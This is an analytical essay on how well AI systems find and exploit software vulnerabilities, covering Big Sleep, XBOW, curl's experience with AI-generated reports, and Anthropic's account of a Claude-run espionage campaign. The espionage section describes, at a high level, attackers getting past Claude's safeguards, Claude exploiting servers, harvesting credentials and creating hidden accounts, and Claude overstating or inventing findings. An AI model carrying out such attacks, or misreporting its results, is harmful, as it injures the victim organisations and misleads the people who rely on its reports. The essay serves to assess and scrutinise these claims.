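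His explanation is plausible but unproven. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompts and did not release the agent's code or output, so outsiders could not check whether the agent had copied its exploits. A copied exploit is as useful to a criminal attacking an unpatched server as an original one. But the exploitation milestone requires the AI to build the exploit itself, and the published evidence does not establish that GPT-4 did.

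In June, the same research group published *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), whose title seemed to answer the main doubt. The group split the work among several GPT-4 agents. A planner explored a website and decided what to try on which pages. A manager chose among six specialists, most of them built for one kind of attack or one tool, and could send a specialist back with more detailed instructions. If one approach failed, the team could try another without relying on a single agent to change its approach.

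The "zero-days" that Zhu and colleagues used were flaws that people had already found and published with CVE numbers between February and May 2024. Zhu and colleagues withheld the descriptions from the agents, chose flaws disclosed after GPT-4's training data ended, and checked that the agents did not look them up. They defined a zero-day as a flaw unknown to whoever runs the affected system. Under the more usual definition, these were n-days, or already disclosed flaws, whose descriptions were hidden from the agents. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a similar system, put "zero-day vulnerabilities" in quotation marks.

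*AutoPentest* reports that in the first version of the paper, the team of agents exploited 53% of 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts. A later version puts the figure at 42% of 14 flaws, with an 18% success rate for a single attempt. Over five attempts, the team did about twice as well as a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws. Two conventional scanners exploited none.

Rediscovering a hidden flaw is a fair test of searching, since the agents had to find it themselves, but an agent searching for a real zero-day has no assurance that one exists. Zhu and colleagues also included only web flaws that they could reproduce by hand and that gave a clear sign when an attack succeeded. They supplied user accounts where an attack needed one and gave each specialist agent documents about its kind of attack.

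### How Naptime and Big Sleep worked

Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for zero-days so that vendors can fix them, thought some of the doubt came from bad tests. Meta had concluded from its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two Project Zero researchers, pointed out that June that the benchmark gave a model a whole source file and required it to reply at once with an input that would crash the program. The model could not explain its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked.

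Project Zero had been building a scaffold called Naptime since mid-2023. It let a model work more as a human researcher does:

1. The model looks up functions in a code browser and sees where else the program uses them, so the whole program does not have to fit into its context window.
2. It forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, such as a length that nobody checks.
3. It writes a Python script that produces an input to test the hypothesis.
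4. It runs the program on that input in a debugger, which can pause at a chosen line and show the values in memory. An added tool, AddressSanitizer, stops the program when it touches memory that it should not.
5. If nothing happens, the model revises the hypothesis or the input. If the program crashes, the model reports success and a separate controller checks the crash.

A wrong hypothesis therefore produces no crash and, unlike the invented flaws sent to Stenberg, no report. Each attempt in the benchmark could take up to 16 steps. The researchers ran up to 20 separate attempts on each problem because a model rarely explored several ideas well in one.

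The scores for GPT-4 Turbo show how much the scaffold contributed. A score of 1.00 means that the model solved every problem.

| Test | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| The same, with an easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

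For the two memory-corruption rows, the original prompt's scores also include the benefit of AddressSanitizer.

On the buffer-overflow test, one attempt with tools did far better than 20 without them. The memory-corruption result is less impressive. Glazunov and Brand found that some programs contained an unintended shortcut, a check that crashed on almost any unexpected character. When they removed it, the best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55.

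Project Zero did not claim that the doubters were wrong about real software. Every benchmark program was small and contained a flaw, while much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look in a large system. Project Zero thought the tools needed "substantial progress" before they could make much difference to its daily work.

Naptime became Big Sleep, a joint project with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. To narrow the search, the team concentrated on variant analysis, which means looking for flaws similar to one already fixed. A vendor may correct a mistake in one function and overlook the same mistake in another. The earlier fix gives the model a definite starting point, so it does not have to choose among thousands of functions.

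### The SQLite flaw

Big Sleep's first extensive trial on real software used SQLite, which is built into a great many programs. A semifinalist in a DARPA competition had already found a less serious bug in it. According to Google Project Zero, people collected recent changes to SQLite, removed the trivial ones, and gave the agent the description and text of each remaining change. They asked it to look for related problems in the current code.

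In the successful run, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and began with a change to how SQLite plans certain queries. It wrote that the new code might handle a query's conditions incorrectly, but was vague about how. Its first test failed because it needed a component missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent found a built-in alternative, generate_series, which produces a list of numbers, and then wrote a query that crashed the program. It explained the cause clearly only after the crash.

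SQLite normally identifies a column by zero or a positive number, but uses −1 to mean a row's ID. The flaw was that the function behind generate_series did not handle this exception. When a query specified a particular row ID, the function subtracted one from −1, got −2, and used the result as a position in a list in memory. It then wrote over other data two places before the start of the list. A one-line query could trigger the flaw, which had little to do with the change the agent had started from.

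Fuzzing had missed the flaw for several reasons. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, tested SQLite without generate_series. Another harness contained an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. After finding the flaw, the team ran the AFL fuzzer on a suitable version for 150 hours of processor time without reproducing it. The comparison somewhat favoured the agent, because AFL mostly produces invalid queries when it alters database commands at random.

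The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google believed this was the first "public example" of an AI agent discovering an "exploitable" memory error that nobody had known about, in software that many people use.

Each qualification narrows the claim. "Exploitable" excludes the semifinalist's SQLite bug, which caused only a crash. "AI agent" excludes fuzzers that use a model only for preparation, and also Mayhem if AI means a language model. "Public" allows for finds that were kept private. Google did not claim to have built a working exploit. It judged the flaw likely to be exploitable based on how the flaw overwrote a nearby pointer, a value that holds the location of other data.

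The find met the discovery milestone for a system based on a language model and refuted the claim that such systems could not find new vulnerabilities. People had chosen the program and the starting points, but none of them knew about the flaw. However, Google called the results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective.

### Language models as helpers for fuzzers

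In November 2024, Google announced 26 new vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found with harnesses written or improved by language models. One was in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the internet, and had probably been in the code for two decades. Google had reported it to OpenSSL's developers on 16 September, about two weeks before it reported the SQLite flaw.

These flaws came from a fuzzer searching for crashes in the usual way, not from a model reading the code and suspecting an error. The model wrote a harness, corrected it when it would not compile, ran it, fixed obvious mistakes and later helped sort the crashes. This automated much of the preparation that had kept fuzzing dependent on people since 2016, and the harnesses reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects.

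Google called the OpenSSL flaw one of the first in critical software that language models had discovered, but a strict sceptic could credit the fuzzer instead. Google believed that the existing human-written harnesses could not have found the flaw, so the distinction matters little to OpenSSL users, but it matters more for a forecast that names "AI" as the finder. The 26 finds were few compared with the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix over eight years, although they came from projects that it had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

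### One hundred runs on the Linux kernel

In May 2025 Sean Heelan, an experienced vulnerability researcher, published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. It describes how he tested OpenAI's o3 model, without fuzzers, agents or tools, on ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He began with a use-after-free flaw that he had found himself. In this kind of flaw, a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, so an attacker may be able to put something else there.

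Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of relevant code and asked it 100 times to look for that type of flaw. It found the flaw in eight runs and reported no bug in 66. He also counted 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, so either one of them is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

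A researcher can get more use from an 8% success rate by repeating the question. If each run has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − 0.92ⁿ, which reaches 90% after 28 runs. Someone would also have to review the roughly eight false alarms those runs would produce.

Heelan then gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, covering every command that ksmbd accepts. It found the original flaw only once in 100 runs. At that rate, a 90% chance of finding it would take about 230 runs. But among the other reports he noticed a similar flaw he had not known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899. When one connection logged a user out, it could free memory that a second connection was still using.

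Finding the flaw required following two simultaneous connections, and Heelan believed this was the first public case of a language model finding a flaw of that kind. He also realised from the report that his proposed fix for the flaw he had found himself was inadequate. Some of o3's earlier reports had already described the problem with that fix.

He wrote that the report had shifted his expectations of AI's usefulness in vulnerability research, because results since GPT-4 had never quite lived up to "the hope or the hype" until o3. He did not think o3 would replace expert researchers, and he had done much of the work himself by selecting the code, naming the type of flaw, and recognising the one good report among roughly 50 bad ones. His experiment is strong evidence that a model could find a difficult new flaw by reasoning, but not that it could run a search unaided.

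In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. Google's threat-intelligence staff had seen signs of the preparations, and Big Sleep helped identify the flaw in time for a fix. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. The hint from human analysts narrowed the search, much as an earlier fix does in variant analysis. Outsiders had to rely on Google's account of what the attackers intended.

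### The doubts that lasted longer

False alarms remained a serious problem long after the first real finds. On 6 May 2025, two weeks before Heelan's post, Stenberg announced that curl would immediately ban anyone who sent it worthless AI-generated reports. Willison (2025) quoted him as saying the project had "still not seen a single valid security report done with AI help". According to heise's *cURL maintainer*, a report about a function that does not exist in curl finally prompted the announcement.

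Stenberg's experience is consistent with Google's. Big Sleep could report a flaw only after making the program crash, and Google's researchers checked the result. Many people who wrote to curl apparently checked nothing, because they might earn a reward and lost almost nothing if a report was false. The same model could therefore help a careful researcher and, when used carelessly, burden a maintainer with false reports.

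Stenberg had predicted much of this in January 2024. He expected more AI-generated rubbish, and by May 2025 he was comparing it to an attack meant to overwhelm the project. He was also "convinced" that better AI tools would appear, and later in 2025 curl's developers began fixing bugs that a researcher had found with AI code scanners. Willison called the result especially notable because of Stenberg's earlier complaints. Stenberg's third prediction, that a small human check would improve the results "for a long time into the future", had no date, but it fits Heelan's experiment well.

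Models also continued to do poorly in academic tests, though researchers began to question what those tests measured. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) described tests in which models did little better than random guessing when asked to tell vulnerable code from its patched version. The paper introduced a new set of 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code that included the surrounding code and data needed to judge them. In the file-sharing program, for instance, the multiplication is harmless if another function has already limited the picture's width and height. Neither a model nor a person can tell whether this has happened by looking only at the multiplication. Big Sleep's code browser let the agent look for such a function.

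The cost of using models to find vulnerabilities was harder to establish. Fang's figure of $8.80 covered only running the model on flaws that had been described to it, not the labour of preparing the targets. Google did not publish the total cost of finding the SQLite vulnerability. Heelan's 100 runs needed no elaborate system, but an expert had to read the output. Until systems could check most of their own results, reviewing the output could still be expensive even if the runs were cheap.

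The doubt about exploitation lasted longest. The finds at Google and by Heelan contradicted what Rohlf had said about discovery in April 2024, but none included a working exploit built by the model. They therefore left standing his claim that there was little evidence of models exploiting "complex or novel" vulnerabilities. By April 2026, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* described exploitation as something a researcher could ask a model to do. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had autonomously built eight working exploits from 18 recent security patches for Firefox. These were n-day exploits, so the model had patches showing where the flaws were, but Firefox was a much harder target than the websites in the 2024 tests.

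## Bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits as early signs of attack capability

After the first finds of 2024, companies with AI tools for finding flaws began to publish results such as first place in a ranking, most of the flaws found in one project in a year, or several hundred vulnerabilities at once. These results could warn defenders of attacks, since a system that finds flaws for a researcher could also find them for a criminal. The warning would be useful only if the results measured a skill that attackers need and improved well before attackers had that skill.

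### How finders earn points and credit

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other organisations and ranks the people who report flaws by the points they earn. Under the rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, a reporter gains 7 points when an organisation accepts a report and loses 10 for spam. A payment adds 10 to 50 more, depending on how it compares with the organisation's average. Four accepted reports with the smallest payments earn 68 points, while one with the largest earns 57. HackerOne also calculates the average validity and severity of each person's reports. But a ranking by total points favours anyone who can send many valid reports, which an automated system can do more easily than a person.

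A CVE entry can credit whoever found the flaw, even if the flaw is trivial or the finder did not build an exploit. The credit often names a person. For example, OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*, a database record of a flaw in curl, credits Joshua Rogers, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists finders by name and employer. Outsiders often learn that AI found a flaw only if the finder or the employer announces it, so a count of AI credits depends partly on publicity.

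### XBOW on HackerOne

XBOW, a start-up, sells an AI system that attacks customers' websites to find weaknesses. In June 2025 the system became the first of its kind to top HackerOne's US bug bounty ranking. XBOW had previously given it the source code of open-source programs, but on HackerOne it tested live websites without their code, much as an outside attacker would.

The company had submitted nearly 1,060 reports. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives outcomes for 1,044 of them:

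| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Accepted and resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved | 303 |
| Duplicate of another report | 208 |
| Informative, with no fix required | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

Organisations had ruled on 886 XBOW reports and accepted 433 of them, or 49%. If the duplicates also described real flaws, the share rises to 72%. Neither figure matches XBOW's statement that the organisations had confirmed "every submission" as a real security issue.

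XBOW said that over the previous 90 days, organisations had rated 54 of its reports critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. About a third were high or critical. But these ratings cover 885 reports, more than twice the number accepted, so at least half were for reports that organisations had rejected, marked as duplicates or not yet decided on.

Most of the flaws were of types common on websites, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form, and cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser. Some allowed remote code execution. XBOW also found a previously unknown flaw in Palo Alto Networks' remote-access product, GlobalProtect. The flaw affected more than 2,000 machines.

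To reduce false alarms, XBOW built programs it called validators. For cross-site scripting, a validator opened the page in a browser and checked that the planted code ran. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt said he had given listeners "good reasons not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

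XBOW described the finds as fully automated, but its staff had chosen which kinds of flaw to concentrate on. They also built a scoring system to pick promising websites and interpreted each organisation's rules partly by hand. One organisation removed XBOW from its programme because the rules did not allow automatic scanners. Because of HackerOne's policy on automated tools, XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission. XBOW did not say how many reports its reviewers held back, so the 49% acceptance rate reflects both the system and its reviewers.

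### The larger counts of early 2026

Four announcements between January and April 2026 reported more flaws, or more serious ones, in software that experts had already searched for years. In all four cases, the AI had the source code.

| Search | Flaws | Who confirmed them | Rated high | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE on OpenSSL, January | 12 | OpenSSL's maintainers | 1 | None announced |
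| Claude Opus 4.6 on open-source projects, February | Over 500 | Anthropic and outside researchers it brought in | All, by Anthropic's own rating | No count |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox, March | 22 | Mozilla | 14 | 2, with protections removed |
| Claude Mythos Preview on Firefox, April | 271 | Mozilla | About 180, in secondary accounts | No count |

AISLE, a security start-up, said its analyser had found all 12 flaws in OpenSSL's release of 27 January. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, confirmed that the company had reported all 12, although OpenSSL also credits a researcher elsewhere for one of them. The company also claimed 13 of the 14 CVE numbers assigned to OpenSSL for 2025, and *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) repeated the figure. The share is striking, but the total is small, and maintainers rated ten of the January flaws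 low. In the one they rated high, OpenSSL copied a value into a fixed-size space without checking its length, before it had verified the message. An attacker could use this flaw to crash the program and might be able to run code, depending on the computer's other protections.

Anthropic reported the figure of more than 500 flaws when it released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues gave the model debuggers and fuzzers without instructions on how to use them. The team looked only for memory errors, because a crash makes these fairly easy to confirm. One was in CGIF, a GIF library that assumed compressing an image never makes it larger. The compression method keeps a table of patterns and inserts an extra code when the table fills up. The model found that an image could fill the table often enough to make the output larger than the space reserved for it. Carlini and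 colleagues noted that a fuzzer could execute every line of CGIF without triggering this error.

The example is good evidence of skill, but the total of 500 is less certain. Anthropic rated the flaws' severity itself and had only begun to report them to maintainers, who might have disagreed. When Anthropic used the same model on Firefox, Mozilla made the final judgement. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. Many of the reports were crashes that Anthropic had not checked individually, because Mozilla had asked it to send everything.

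In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the model could exploit the flaws it had found. They ran it several hundred times for about $4,000, and required each exploit to read and write a file on the target computer. The model succeeded with only two flaws, and only because the test version of Firefox lacked the sandbox that normally limits what a hijacked page can do to the rest of the computer. On this evidence, the number of flaws the model found greatly overstated its ability to attack a browser.

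Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the April total "an extraordinary number". Mozilla had reason to take the findings seriously, since it had to write and release the fixes. It said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Anthropic ran the search that found 22 flaws and Mozilla ran the one that found 271, and nothing suggests that they put in equal effort, so the rise does not mean that Mythos Preview was twelve times as capable.

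The total also depends on what is counted. Secondary accounts report that Mozilla credited only three CVE entries to the model by name, so the same work would count as 271 fixes or three CVE credits.

### Curl's reports, from junk to overload

Curl's maintainers had to review security reports that other people produced with AI tools. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) estimated that about 20% of the security reports curl received that year were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour each. Assuming three people and half an hour, the team spent about 30 hours reviewing reports for every real vulnerability.

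HackerOne's penalty points didn't help, because a reporter who lost points could open a new account. According to LWN, Stenberg also asked reporters to declare AI use, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Curl ended its bounty in January 2026, the same month AISLE's 12 OpenSSL flaws became public. Both events involved AI-generated reports, so the number of reports alone could not have shown whether the tools had become better or merely more popular.

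The junk reports then largely disappeared. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) dated the change to about March and said reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, with far better quality. Three AI tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of those fixes were for vulnerabilities.

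In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the report to Stenberg, who had accepted an offer of access but never received it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing", though he added that he could judge it on only one project.

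Stenberg's result is compatible with Mozilla's because, as he acknowledged, other AI tools had already helped remove many of curl's easier bugs, and a single scan is a small test. The scan also did not find everything. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that curl's June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for one update. AISLE claimed credit for six of them. Maintainers rated four of the 18 medium and 14 low.

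Curl joined another Anthropic scanning service in the autumn and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for vulnerabilities, so they might have accepted more of the same reports a few months earlier.

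By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, including one rated high, the first since 2023. Stenberg (2026) announced that one in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* without naming the finder. A forecaster who tracked the total would have inferred a steep rise in danger, although the number of serious flaws had barely changed. The share of AI-assisted reports had also stopped being informative. Stenberg said AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months, so the share could not rise further.

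### How much warning the counts gave

The public record offers one sequence to test. Big Sleep's SQLite flaw of October 2024 can serve as the first AI credit, XBOW's ranking as the first credit for volume, and the criminal zero-day exploit that Google announced in May 2026 as the first known attack tool of its kind. The first gap is eight months and the second 11, which makes 19 months in all. The choice of starting event changes the answer considerably:

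| Starting event | Date | Months to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep finds a flaw in SQLite | October 2024 | 19 |
| XBOW tops HackerOne's US ranking | June 2025 | 11 |
| AISLE has three of the year's first four OpenSSL CVEs | September 2025 | 8 |
| AISLE has all 12 flaws in one OpenSSL release | January 2026 | 4 |

Someone who counts Mayhem as AI could measure the gap from its 2014 run on Debian and get about 12 years. Each starting point is defensible, and nobody had agreed on one beforehand.

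Even with an agreed start, one sequence is almost no guide to how long the next might take. In the simplest model of waiting times, the exponential distribution, the event has the same chance of happening each month until it happens. After a single wait of t months, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from t ÷ 3.69 to t ÷ 0.0253. A wait of 19 months is therefore consistent with an average wait of anywhere from about five months to more than 60 years.

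The final date is also uncertain. May 2026 is when Google announced the exploit, not when criminals first had one, and Google only believed that AI had helped to develop it. Companies publicise their successes quickly while criminals hide theirs, so defenders would probably appear first in the public record even if both had gained the ability on the same day.

Most of the counts also did not measure the skill that this exploit required. The exploit got past a login check, whereas Anthropic's 500 flaws were memory errors in programs whose source code the model could read. XBOW's website flaws are a closer match, and XBOW found them without source code. An attacker may need to combine several flaws to get through the layers of protection in a browser such as Firefox, but may need only one to break into a poorly maintained website.

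Unpublished work also distorts the totals. AISLE reported six further OpenSSL problems that maintainers fixed before the faulty code reached any release, and these received no CVE numbers. Searches that find nothing are rarely announced. AISLE, XBOW and Anthropic all sell the systems behind their totals, and AISLE titled a September 2026 post "AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero".

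A rising count may even mean that attacks will become harder, because maintainers usually fix what researchers report. According to The Next Web, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, argued that the browser's defects were "finite" and that defenders could "finally find them all". Curl's maintainers were still confirming new flaws after hundreds of AI-prompted fixes, which gives some reason to doubt this. Stenberg also observed that people use AI to look for similar mistakes near each newly published fix. But almost all the new flaws were minor, which is roughly what we would expect if Holley were right and curl had already fixed its worst ones.

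Counts of working exploits would be a better warning than counts of flaws. Ben Asher and colleagues expected the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them to close soon, and the eight Firefox exploits that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview in June 2026 are some evidence for that forecast. An earlier test produced two exploits, but it used different flaws, and the later test started from patches, so the rise from two to eight does not measure the rate of progress.

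## The AI-run espionage campaign reported in 2025

Companies that supply AI models can sometimes see how attackers use them, because the attackers' requests pass through the companies' servers. Anthropic drew on such records for *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its account of a spying operation in which its model Claude did most of the hands-on work. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and published the account on 13 November. It called the attackers GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them.

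Anthropic believed the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The company had recently warned that AI had reached an inflection point in cybersecurity, and the campaign appeared to confirm this.

### The extortion case a few months earlier

Anthropic had already caught a criminal, GTG-2002, using Claude inside victims' networks. According to its August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), GTG-2002 stole data and threatened to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. GTG-2002 demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more.

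The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands on a computer. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through networks and disguised malware as legitimate software. It then sorted the stolen files, used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal supplied an instruction file with preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets, but Anthropic said Claude still made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including which data to take.

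By November, Anthropic was describing the extortion case as one in which people had remained "very much in the loop". The main change in the espionage campaign was that the operators automated more of the hands-on work. Claude had helped the extortionist during live break-ins, while GTG-1002's operators built a system that ran Claude for hours and took their input at a few points. Control over the outcome did not clearly pass to the AI, however. Claude had helped decide what to steal and how much to demand in the extortion case, whereas people made the final decision about what to take in the espionage campaign.

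Anthropic also called the espionage campaign larger. It had more targets, roughly 30, but probably fewer successful intrusions than the extortionist achieved, since Anthropic confirmed only "a handful". SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, or three to five breaches, and suggested that either the victims' defences had worked well or the AI-driven method had significant limitations.

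### What Claude did and what people decided

GTG-1002's scaffold used Claude Code to divide an attack into tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and hand them to other instances of Claude. The scaffold tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next. It connected Claude to other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to tools. Most of those tools were open-source programs that professional security testers also use, including network scanners, password crackers and database exploitation frameworks. The code the attackers wrote themselves mainly connected these tools.

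Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

People chose the targets with almost no input from Claude. They picked large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They entered each target into the scaffold and got past Claude's safeguards.

**Reconnaissance.** Claude listed the targets' systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses, working on several organisations at once. It also mapped the internal network and picked out valuable databases at one organisation that the group breached. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that Claude sent its findings to a person, who reviewed them before Claude started testing for ways in.

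In Anthropic's example of exploitation, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. Claude wrote an exploit and tested it by checking whether the target's server responded to a machine the attackers controlled. An operator reviewed the findings and approved the break-in only after Claude had run this test on the live system. Claude then used the exploit to get inside.

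Once the operators gave permission, Claude collected passwords and certificates from internal systems, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. The operators reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

Claude had the most freedom when collecting data. In another of Anthropic's examples, it logged in to a database, extracted account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of passwords), created a hidden account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. An operator approved the final selection for removal only after these steps. Anthropic wrote that Claude downloaded the data to a "local system". The operator could still have prevented the theft if this was a machine inside the victim's network, but if it was the attackers' own machine, the data had already been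 stolen and the operator was deciding only what to keep.

Claude kept records of the systems, passwords and data it had found, so that operators could resume an attack or hand it to a colleague. Anthropic saw evidence that the group passed lasting access to other teams, but did not describe what those teams did.

In its summary, Anthropic estimated that each intrusion effort needed perhaps four to six important human decisions. Klein described them to the Wall Street Journal as a few "chokepoints". Technology Magazine (2026) quotes his examples of what operators told the model, including "Don't continue" and a question about whether it was sure of a result. Operators therefore seem to have read at least some of the reports before answering, but Klein did not say how often they refused.

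According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic said that the attackers had to check every claimed result carefully and that this remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A scaffold could check a password by trying it, but judging whether a document was secret or already on the victim's website would be harder to automate.

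### What the 80 to 90% measured

Anthropic's best-known figure changed meaning as people repeated it. In its full report, Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people had contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that Claude had done 80 to 90% of "the campaign". An Ars Technica headline used only the upper figure and applied it to the attack's autonomy: *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

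A share of the whole campaign should include the work of building the scaffold, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part and required intensive human work. If the share covers only tactical work, it can leave out both that and the choice of victims. Neither share measures who controlled the attack.

Anthropic said it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but it gave no formula. Its two detailed examples list the operator's actions beside Claude's and give a range of times for each, so readers can compare counting by actions with counting by time.

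| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Claude's share of the time | Claude's share of the listed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 96–97% | 14 of 16, or 88% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 95–96% | 9 of 11, or 82% |

The time shares compare the shortest times with each other and the longest with each other. The shares of listed actions fall between 80 and 90%, but nothing suggests that Anthropic calculated its figure this way.

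Anthropic could also see only how the attackers used Claude, so its records would probably not include work done elsewhere, such as studying a target by hand or checking a stolen file in another program. The human share of the work may therefore have been higher than 10 to 20%, and the review times in the examples may leave out some of the careful checking that Anthropic said the attackers had to do.

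At the campaign's peak, Claude handled thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic's summary originally gave the rate as thousands per second. The company corrected this on 14 November, a day after publication, but Technology Magazine was still repeating the wrong figure in January 2026. Even the corrected rate is too fast for people typing each instruction, which is good evidence that the work was automated. It does not show how many important choices Claude made, because an ordinary script can also send several requests per second.

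Anthropic also reported that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, and inferred that the model was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. This supports the claim that Claude did the analysis, but it doesn't show whether Claude did 60%, 80% or 95% of the work.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Many security researchers objected that they could not check the account. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can look for in their own systems. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report gave readers nothing they could act on, according to CyberScoop. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This would have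 helped those organisations protect themselves, but nobody else could use the indicators to test the company's claims. The security news site BleepingComputer also asked for technical information and received no answer, according to the copy of its article on DigitPatrox.

Beaumont's other complaint was that the attackers had used familiar techniques that defenders could already detect. Anthropic agreed that the tools were ordinary, but thought this made the case more worrying, because less skilled groups could combine the same tools. The disagreement is about how much Claude added to them. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reported that some researchers thought AI agents automated attacks little better than hacking tools that had existed for decades. Klein estimated that the campaign would have required about ten people without AI,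 but did not explain the estimate. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done as well.

Some critics doubted that Claude could have done so much. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned whether attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do. This objection is weaker than the complaint about missing evidence because, as CyberScoop noted, researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work makes Anthropic's account plausible, but it cannot confirm that these intrusions happened.

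Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells Claude to security teams and used the report to recommend AI for defence. The researcher Daniel Card called the affair a "marketing stunt". According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's competitor Meta, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. LeCun meant that AI companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour. But commercial interest alone is a poor reason to dismiss the report, because it also contained an embarrassing admission that attackers had used Anthropic's product to break into companies and government agencies.

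A more serious problem is that much of the evidence came from records of a model that exaggerated its successes. Anthropic said its investigators had validated the handful of intrusions, but it did not say how. A statement from one of the victims would therefore be valuable, even if it revealed nothing about the attackers.

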